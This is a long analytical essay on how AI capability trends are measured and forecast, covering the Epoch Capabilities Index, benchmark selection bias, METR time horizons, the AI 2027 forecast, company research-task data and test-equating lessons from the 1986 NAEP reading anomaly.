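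Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it, because most models' scores on these tests lie on the flat bottom part of the curve. The ability estimate for a model that does fairly well on such a test may then be too high, which would exaggerate recent progress. The model's scores on older tests limit this error, unless they are already close to the maximum.

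### The trend and the checks on it

Since 2023, the ability of frontier models has risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's progress is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the data and the method.

| What they varied | Result | What the check can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median of 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.64 | A trend that depends on a few unusual tests |
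| Changed how many tests a model must have taken | Similar abilities, but more outliers under a looser rule | Errors from weak links between tests |
| Changed the benchmark that fixes the scale | Very little change in abilities | Dependence on WinoGrande, the usual reference test |
| Added data from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46) | Dependence on the start date |
| Compared tests that developers optimize for with other tests | Abilities 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for tests | Tuning to particular tests, or publishing only good scores |

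Adding the older data made the trend about a quarter slower. Either progress has sped up, or the older models are misplaced because the early data are sparse.

Dropping tests at random can't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. In an earlier example, researchers kept 40 tests from fast-moving domains and 10 from slow ones, so the average pace was 2.6 doublings a year when the true figure was 2. About 95% of random halves of those 50 tests will average between 2.4 and 2.8. Even a half that includes all ten slow tests averages 2.2, which is still too high.

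The pool that Ho and colleagues used is not a random sample of benchmarks. Epoch AI, which maintains it, prioritizes tests that are economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Saturation depends directly on scores, and popularity probably does too. Ho and colleagues also say the pool probably leans towards math and reasoning.

Ho and colleagues compared optimized-for tests with others to look for a more specific bias. They counted a test as optimized-for if at least one of eight AI developers had published a score on it. Because the other tests tended to be newer and harder, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, 9 in the optimized-for group and 10 in the other. When the tests were divided at random, the gap was 0.12 units or more in 22% of cases, on average.

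The check therefore isn't very sensitive. Judging from that 22%, the gap would have had to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison also can't detect training that raises scores on both groups. For example, training a model on a wide range of programming tasks may raise its scores both on programming tests that its developers report and on ones they have never heard of.

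### What does a unit of ability mean?

Lizka argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units. They can show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so the slope of a trend line means little. Lizka is less worried about time horizons, because minutes of human work mean something outside the test. Lizka is skeptical that combining benchmarks solves the problem, but is unsure.

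Ho and colleagues defined their unit by fixing the steepness of WinoGrande at 1, so gaining one unit multiplies a model's odds of answering a WinoGrande question correctly by about 2.7. This definition isn't very useful, because we can infer little from it about what else the model can do.

Epoch AI, which publishes an index using this method, agrees that the absolute slope of the trend is meaningless but says that changes in the slope are informative. It treats the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. That depends on the S-shaped curve being the right shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well. How much ability a few extra points represent near the floor or the ceiling depends on which shape is used, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

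The lack of natural units also changes how selection affects the index. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer rise by 3 a year on programming tests and by 1 a year on tests of some slower-moving skill. Adding the slower tests can leave the trend in ability unchanged, because the method can fit both sets perfectly by having ability rise one unit a year and giving the programming tests a steepness of 3 and the others a steepness of 1. The slower progress then appears as a flatter curve for those tests.

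The index therefore doesn't measure the average pace of progress across domains, even within its own pool. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns of a related problem with its separate indexes for math and software. Each is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show which field has improved faster in the long run.

Some readers of Lizka's essay defended benchmarks or proposed better units. One suggested Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each benchmark becomes a set of contests in which the model with the higher score wins. A rating gap then has a clear meaning, since it gives the probability that one model beats another on a benchmark from the pool. But that probability depends on which benchmarks are in the pool. If a new model beats an old one on nine tests out of ten, the gap is about 380 points. If four of those nine are replaced with tests on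 which the old model wins, the gap is zero.

Another commenter argued that the percentage of correct answers is a reasonable measure when people already use the same test to judge one another. Such tests work for people because those who do well on them also tend to do well at related work. The essay quotes the researcher Greg Burnham, who warns that we can't rely on that correlation in AI systems.

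The index can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), and by their formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year means that time horizons double about every four months. This makes the trend easier to understand, but it also brings in any bias in METR's choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice of whether to use an interpretable unit as a trade-off, since an index without one can combine many more benchmarks.

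### How much evidence do twenty benchmarks provide?

Lizka's other main objection is that benchmarks aren't independent. If 20 of them show the same trend, they may provide only as much evidence as three separate ones. A standard formula shows how this could happen:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Twenty tests with unrelated errors would count as 20 independent tests, but with a correlation of 0.3 they count as three. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because even a thousand would count as 3.3. The formula covers only random errors that the tests partly share. If every test exaggerates progress by the same amount, averaging them doesn't reduce the exaggeration.

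We don't know ρ for trends in AI capability. Epoch AI found that the median correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks was 0.68 within a category and 0.79 across categories. These are correlations between scores, not errors. They are high largely because stronger models do better on nearly everything, and they could be just as high if each benchmark's errors were independent. Epoch AI also cautions that the figures come from relatively few observations, which are subject to selection.

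Similar tests can also get too much weight. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new information. A field with many similar benchmarks can gain extra influence on the index in the same way.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. On the capability benchmarks, models mostly did not rank more similarly on two tests of the same skill than on two tests of different skills. For example, their rankings on reasoning tests agreed about as well with their rankings on knowledge tests as with those on other reasoning tests. A single ability score per model also predicted answers to individual questions nearly as well as a separate score for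 each benchmark.

This supports ranking models by one number, but it also supports Lizka's point about independence. Benchmarks with different names may provide much the same information. Desai and colleagues analysed reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and found that sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. A bias tied to a common format could therefore affect many benchmarks at once.

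The study has its own selection effect because it left out tests that need human graders or multiple exchanges with the model. Those tests might have separated the skills better. Desai and colleagues also point out that one general ability may drive performance on many tests and hide finer differences, and they didn't correct for this.

*Messier* (2026), a dataset of AI agents' results on individual tasks from another collection of benchmarks, ranked 74 models in a similar order to Epoch AI's ranking (correlation 0.84). This supports the order of the models but doesn't confirm the pace of progress, because the ranking would be the same if every gap between models were half as large.

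### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's public version of the method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses more benchmarks than the 38 in the paper. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 166. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of the company's researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

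The paper chose the single set of values that fit the scores best. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to *Alexander Barry*, its page listing the work of the researcher who leads the project. Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and steepness, and publishes a 90% interval for each model. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so a benchmark whose scores often differ from the predictions will probably have less influence. This is sensible if the differences are random, but progress that follows a different path in some domain could also look like noise.

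According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the paper required models to have scores on at least four benchmarks, and the current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The current rule excludes models whose scores are nearly all at the floor or ceiling. It may also make the weakest models look slightly too capable, which would flatten the trend, because a model that would normally get 8% on its fourth test enters the index only if it has a lucky run.

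Steepness varies a lot between tests. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that pace, the rise takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. WeirdML may have a wider mix of easy and hard tasks, or models may be improving more slowly at that kind of work, and the index treats both cases the same way.

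The early part of the record remains weak. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that it left out models from before 2023. Including older, saturated benchmarks would extend the record backwards and show whether the method still works once today's benchmarks are saturated too. Epoch AI does use some older benchmarks, with scores from developers' own reports. It acknowledges that developers may have picked their best results, and reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. If selective reporting affects the older scores most, early models will look too capable and progress too slow.

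### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The index is better suited to detecting a change in pace, because the arbitrary unit cancels out when we divide one period's slope by another's. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one bend and estimated its date from the data. The bend came in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just below the doubling they had required to count it as an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

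Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter method on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of math tests, and WeirdML results. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then added more data and repeated the test.

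The ECI, the time horizons and the math index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The results were similar whether the analysis used only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from three developers.

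The timing is less clear. Epoch AI links the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 but doesn't estimate a separate date for each measure. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration beginning in April 2024, several months before those models arrived. Several other accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

The three measures that sped up also overlap. FrontierMath, an older test called MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition all contribute to both the math index and the ECI. METR's tasks are separate, but METR runs them on many of the same models. All three concentrate on programming and math, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

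WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its results best. Its format may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI says its main constraint was finding benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models. The analysis therefore depends on the few benchmarks that can distinguish among models from both before and after the change, and progress on these may not be typical of AI progress as a whole.

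## How far does the error carry into forecasts?

A forecaster who extends METR's trend needs a starting time horizon, a target and a doubling time. Going from 5 hours, about the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025, to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes five doublings (5 × 2⁵ = 160). The table applies METR's doubling times from before and after it revised its tasks, counting from the release of Opus 4.5.

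| Models used for the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 980 days (July 2028) | 980 days (July 2028) |
| Since 2023 | 825 days (February 2028) | 655 days (September 2027) |
| Since 2024 | 545 days (May 2027) | 445 days (February 2027) |

Changing the tasks moves the forecast date by at most 170 days, while changing the start of the trend moves it by up to 435 days on the original tasks and 535 on the revised ones. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI found on three of its four measures, and on whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. It hadn't returned by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues at METR put the doubling time at about 3.6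 months.

The calculation behind the table is:

days to target = T × log₂(H / h)

Here T is the doubling time in days, h the starting time horizon and H the target. If h is twice as high as it should be, the forecast for any target is too early by one doubling time, which is 131 days on the revised tasks since 2023. The effect of an error in T grows with the number of doublings needed to reach the target. METR's revision changed T by 34 days, which moves the date by 170 days for a target five doublings away and by 340 days for one ten doublings away. A twofold error in h therefore moves the forecast more than a 34-day error in T only when the target is less than about four doublings away.

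### Forecasts about tests that already existed

Forecasts about an existing benchmark avoid most of the selection in a backtest, because nobody can choose the benchmark's tasks to suit the models that will decide the outcome. But these forecasts can't extend very far into the future. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that we can't forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge it.

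In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two existing tests, MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, so they underestimated progress on both tests and missed most of it on MATH.

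A larger group did much better a few years later. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median predictions with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
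|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters underestimated progress on four tests, though only barely on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. On a logit scale, the median forecasts for the four tests scored in percentages add up to about 80% of the actual progress. Some forecasters may have started from lower scores, because the survey showed older figures for SWE-bench Verified for its first several weeks.

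Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects, from the reasons some of them gave, that many didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, since these might bring more scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to approach the ceiling because developers were working hard to raise them. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning was sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81%.

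People chose these tests because the tests interested them, so we can't infer from accurate forecasts here how well anyone could predict progress on neglected kinds of work. The AI Digest survey concentrated on skills useful for AI research, and developers were competing on several of its tests. Forecasts on the survey's other questions missed by more, some too low and others too high. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

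Forecasts of time horizons are harder to judge because METR has changed its tasks. In late 2025, when the longest measured time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, about a dozen METR employees took part in an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, provided METR was still publishing a comparable figure. A seven-month doubling time would have given about 10 hours by then. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is between the poll's two thresholds, but it was measured on METR's new set of tasks.

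Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra later calculated that, from the same 5-hour start, the trend since 2019 would have implied about 16 hours, the trend since 2024 43 hours, and the trend from 2025 alone 54 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought that extending only the latest year's trend would have been wiser. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours on the sorts of software tasks METR uses, if anyone could measure it.

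The January forecast was much closer to METR's 27 hours. But a new task that takes a person 20 hours may be harder for AI than an old one of the same length. If so, the best models would score higher on the old tasks, and the March guess would look less extreme. Both the poll and Cotra's forecasts were for a fixed date, but the test could change.

### The curve behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's chart is *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. According to Transformer, the group called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The scenario's timeline model extended METR's record of time horizons, including the backtested early points.

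In one version of the model, the doubling time stayed constant. In a faster version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes T days, then n doublings take:

days = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This total never exceeds 10T, however many doublings we add. If T is 131 days, the time horizon would become infinite after 1,310 days, or about three and a half years.

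Past data make it very hard to tell which version is right. If both curves start with a doubling time of 131 days, their predictions differ by only 2% after six months, far less than METR's uncertainty about any single model. After three years, they differ by a factor of more than 400, so choosing between them on fairly weak evidence can completely change the forecast.

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that its superexponential curve was poorly justified and that its forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. If the target is 15 doublings away, lowering the measured starting time horizon by a factor of a thousand adds about ten doublings. With a constant doubling time of 131 days, this delays the forecast date by 1,310 days. On the superexponential curve, the delay is only 176 days, because the extra doublings come at the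 end, when each takes very little time.

Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised it, but still considered superexponential growth plausible. In support of that possibility, Cotra notes that someone debugging one problem for an hour can't usefully hand parts of the job to others, but a month-long software project splits into pieces fairly well. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much longer projects by dividing them up, and its time horizon would then rise sharply. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

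The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In August, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes. A commenter, β-redex, pointed out that the scenario's superexponential line reached 4 hours by the end of the year, more than three doublings higher. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, noted that the scenario predicted SWE-bench scores of 85% by the end of August, when the best was about 75%. Scores were still below 85% in December.

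In 2026 the group's next model was wrong in the opposite direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the original scenario, and all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

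The main evidence for this revision came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not from a new benchmark result. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Using internal evidence avoids the problems of a backtest, but outsiders can't check how METR chose or weighed it.

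Lifland and colleagues also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median moved earlier, to February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but if the surprise was very unlikely under the model, the remaining runs come from a small part of its range of assumptions, which nobody had much reason to check carefully beforehand. When they also required the runs to match one more estimate about the recent past, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved to a later date.

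### Research tasks inside AI companies

Data on how well AI does the daily work of OpenAI's researchers are a useful check on benchmark trends, since nobody chose this work because models fail at it or because a program can score it. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

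A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* but with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, extended the record. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

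Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these data contradict the benchmark trends. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the best time horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for real tasks at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Naam attributes part of the gap to selection, since benchmarks favor tasks that a machine can score.

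The size of the gap is doubtful, however, because METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours; Naam reconstructed it from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. METR's own figure two months later was almost the same, 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate, a much easier standard than 80%. GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. If a similar ratio holds for the newest models, METR's 27 hours corresponds to about 5 hours at 80%, and the gap with OpenAI shrinks from 133-fold to about 25-fold. Naam also gives more believable ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, from a comparison that matches the models on each side.

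We can also compare the two at METR's usual 50% threshold. The time horizons in the table below come from drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the middle of OpenAI's two time bands.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These figures are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve has to extend from tasks of at least two hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, the 16 minutes is close to Naam's estimate of 12. Naam's conclusion that real-world progress has been dramatically slower than the forecasts looks right at 80%. At 50%, performance on real tasks has improved only somewhat more slowly than on METR's, and METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the October figure.

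Part of the difference between the thresholds may come from failures that have little to do with task length. Researchers sometimes make requests that are vague or turn out to be impossible. If more than one request in five can't succeed for such reasons, no agent can reach an 80% success rate at any task length. METR tries to remove such tasks from its collection, so a strict threshold widens the gap between benchmarks and real work.

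The remaining twelvefold gap also reflects several differences in measurement. OpenAI's November rates leave out tasks on which a person stepped in, though the agent might have succeeded alone on some of them. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so counting every success would more than double the rate in that band. METR's human times come mostly from people who are new to a problem, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need without timing anyone. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, the same job will count as a shorter task and the agent's time horizon will come out lower.

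Real work has selection effects too, because researchers decide which tasks to give an agent. They may keep for themselves the tasks they expect it to fail, which raises its success rate. As agents improve, researchers also hand over harder tasks, which can hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human corrects for some of this, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

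Google drew a more cautious conclusion than Anthropic. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Models were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. METR's estimate for Anthropic was of how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Companies may also differ in how much they rely on agents.

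The choice between benchmark tasks and real ones changes a forecast even more than the choice of start date. METR's trend, starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, reaches 160 hours in about nine months, or August 2027. The trend on OpenAI's own tasks, starting from 2 hours and 13 minutes and doubling every five months, takes about 31 months, or until May 2029. The lower starting point accounts for about 13 months of the difference, and the slower doubling for the other nine.

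## What would a trend estimate free of these effects require?

Selection affects a capability trend at several points, so removing its effects requires several changes. Most of the methods already exist in survey research, psychology and school testing. They take time and money, and some make the estimate less precise.

### Sampling tasks from real work

METR wrote that revising its tasks had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. Pollsters handle a similar problem by drawing names at random from a sampling frame, a list of the people they might interview. A benchmark's frame could be a list of jobs, with a rule for drawing tasks that doesn't depend on how models score. Domains where models improve quickly would then be no more likely to be tested than domains where they improve slowly.

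Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this in *GDPval*. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each, and ended up with 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared unlabeled work from models and a human.

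The selection still relied on judgment at several points. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. OpenAI's models also flagged tasks that seemed too simple, though the experts made the final decision. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released cover only 14% of the tasks on the government list for these occupations. Every occupation also has the same number of tasks, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion.

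An analyst can fix the last problem by weighting the scores by wages. The restriction to digital work is harder to correct for, and it probably matters more, because AI may well be improving faster at computer work than at other work. GDPval includes registered nurses, for example, but only the work they do at a computer.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork as their frame. They removed categories that didn't suit a standardized test, such as those requiring physical work or contact with clients, which left 43. They collected 550 past projects from freelancers. After review and some additions from elsewhere, the benchmark has 240 projects from 23 categories. They didn't use model performance to exclude individual projects, but they left out content writing and related categories because AI could already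 do many of those projects.

Even a small exclusion of this kind can affect the trend. Suppose writing projects had made up 5% of the total, and the best agent could have completed 60% of them at launch and 90% a year later. With writing included, the best score would have risen from 5.4% to 43.7%, instead of from 2.5% to 41.3%. The gain in percentage points is almost the same, but the score would have grown about 8-fold instead of 17-fold. On the logit scale, the gain would be about a fifth smaller.

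A good sampling rule also doesn't determine which population of tasks to sample. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human's on 39% of GDPval comparisons, but it matched or beat the human on only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks draw on real work, but the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 for GDPval's released tasks, and include much more video, 3D modeling and design. The grading rules differ too. GDPval is probably the better choice for studying office work, but neither benchmark represents work in general.

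Realistic tasks also take a lot of expert time to grade. For GDPval, three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at 220 tasks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. That is about 2,000 hours per model, or less if graders ranked several models' work at once. Backtesting a dozen older models could therefore take more than 20,000 hours. OpenAI's automatic grader is much cheaper and agrees with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. But it agrees less well with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, so a historical chart based on it could have a new error that grows over time.

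### Fixing the plan before the models exist

Preregistration means publishing a dated research plan before collecting the data. For a capability trend, the plan would specify the scoring rule, which future models to test, what scaffold to give them and how to fit the line. This prevents most p-hacking, because the researchers make their choices before they know which ones would give a striking result.

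The tasks also have to stay fixed, but publishing them would let developers train on them. Researchers can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the task files. Anyone who later sees the files can recalculate the hash, which will almost certainly be different if even one character has changed.

The Remote Labor Index is a partial example. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private and use only those for scoring. They chose the projects before the release of the models that produced the later rise to 41.3%, so they can't have picked projects to suit those models' results.

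They still had some freedom in the analysis. They ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, scoring 1.7% and 0.8%, and used the higher score in their main results. They reported both scores, and using a model's best result is sensible. But the other models had only one scaffold each, so GPT-5 had an extra chance to do well. A preregistered plan could give every model the same number of tries.

If the tasks are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam could be audited because its questions were public. The secrecy is also incomplete, since testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. A plan can also become outdated if, for example, new models no longer work with the chosen scaffold. The researchers then have to depart from the plan, but they can say so and, where possible, also report the planned analysis.

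### How schools compare different tests

Even a well-planned benchmark eventually needs new tasks. School examiners who want to track students' ability can't use the same questions forever either, so they repeat some questions, called anchor items, and use them to put the old and new exams on one scale. This method is called test equating.

Suppose an exam in 2024 and another in 2026 share 20 anchor questions, and the rest are different.

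| Students | Score on the anchor questions | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 60% (old questions) |
| 2026 | 60% | 55% (new questions) |

The later students did better on the questions that both groups answered, so their lower scores in the last column must be due to harder new questions.

We can estimate the real change by converting the scores to logits. The 2024 students have a logit of 0 on the anchors and 0.405 on the other old questions, so those questions are 0.405 logits easier. The 2026 students have a logit of 0.405 on the anchors, so we would expect 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81 on the other old questions, which is a score of 69%. On a fair comparison, the students improved from 60% to 69%.

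This works only if the anchors are as hard as before. If the examiners moved them to the end of the exam, when students are tired, the 2026 group might score 50% on them instead of 60%. The same calculation would then show no improvement. AI benchmarks are more likely to have the opposite problem. If the anchor questions leaked into the training data and later models scored 70% on them, the estimate would be 78%, which exaggerates the gain. METR left about 100 tasks unchanged when it revised its collection, and these could serve as anchors if developers haven't trained on them.

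### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known failure of this kind happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. Its 1986 results showed a steep fall in reading ability among 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found the drop "unbelievable." Thirteen-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did results in other subjects. Test publishers and state officials told NAEP they had seen no similar decline. NAEP officials checked the sampling and statistics for errors, and even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on a testing day had upset the students, but found no explanation.

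*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists several changes to the test, including a new definition of the age groups and a move from three testing periods a year to one. The education department appointed a panel, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford, to investigate. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the panel's finding that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that reading had really declined, partly because schools were teaching less phonics.

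An experiment called a bridge study provided better evidence. In 1988, NAEP gave the 1984 version of the test to one group of students and the 1986 version to another. The two groups should be equally able on average, so any large difference in their scores must come from the test.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Reading ability had declined slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's (1990) summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The large apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the questions had moved to different places in the test booklets and that students' answers could depend on which questions came before them, but adds that the reasons may never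 be fully understood.

Zwick and colleagues drew the lesson, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They recommended that new questions count towards long-term trends only after NAEP had used them in two consecutive assessments. NAEP also became much more cautious about seemingly trivial changes, according to Zwick's *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (1992).

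NAEP investigated the 1986 result because it was hard to believe. A smaller error might have passed as a real decline. Readers of AI charts expect fast progress, so a revision that makes progress look somewhat faster is unlikely to raise much suspicion. Bridge studies are therefore most useful when every revision includes one.

### Running old and new tests together

A bridge study for AI runs the old and new tasks on the same models and publishes both trends, as METR did for some of its models in January 2026. This should be easier with models than with students, because a student who takes two long tests gets tired and may learn from the first, while a model with fixed weights can start each attempt afresh.

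METR didn't use exactly the same models for its two trends since 2023, but this hardly affected the difference between them. Six record-setting models have published estimates on both sets of tasks. A straight line through those six gives a doubling time of about 172 days on the original tasks and 137 on the revised ones, which is nearly the same reduction as METR reported.

A bridge study requires models that testers can still run, but companies withdraw many models. Besides the weights, testers need the original scaffold and tools, because these also affect the result. Patwardhan and colleagues published their prompts and the exact versions of most of the software they gave OpenAI's models. But they ran Claude through its public app, which Anthropic can change at any time. Some agents in the Remote Labor Index could use separate AI models to make images, speech and video, so repeating those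 tests exactly would require preserving those models too.

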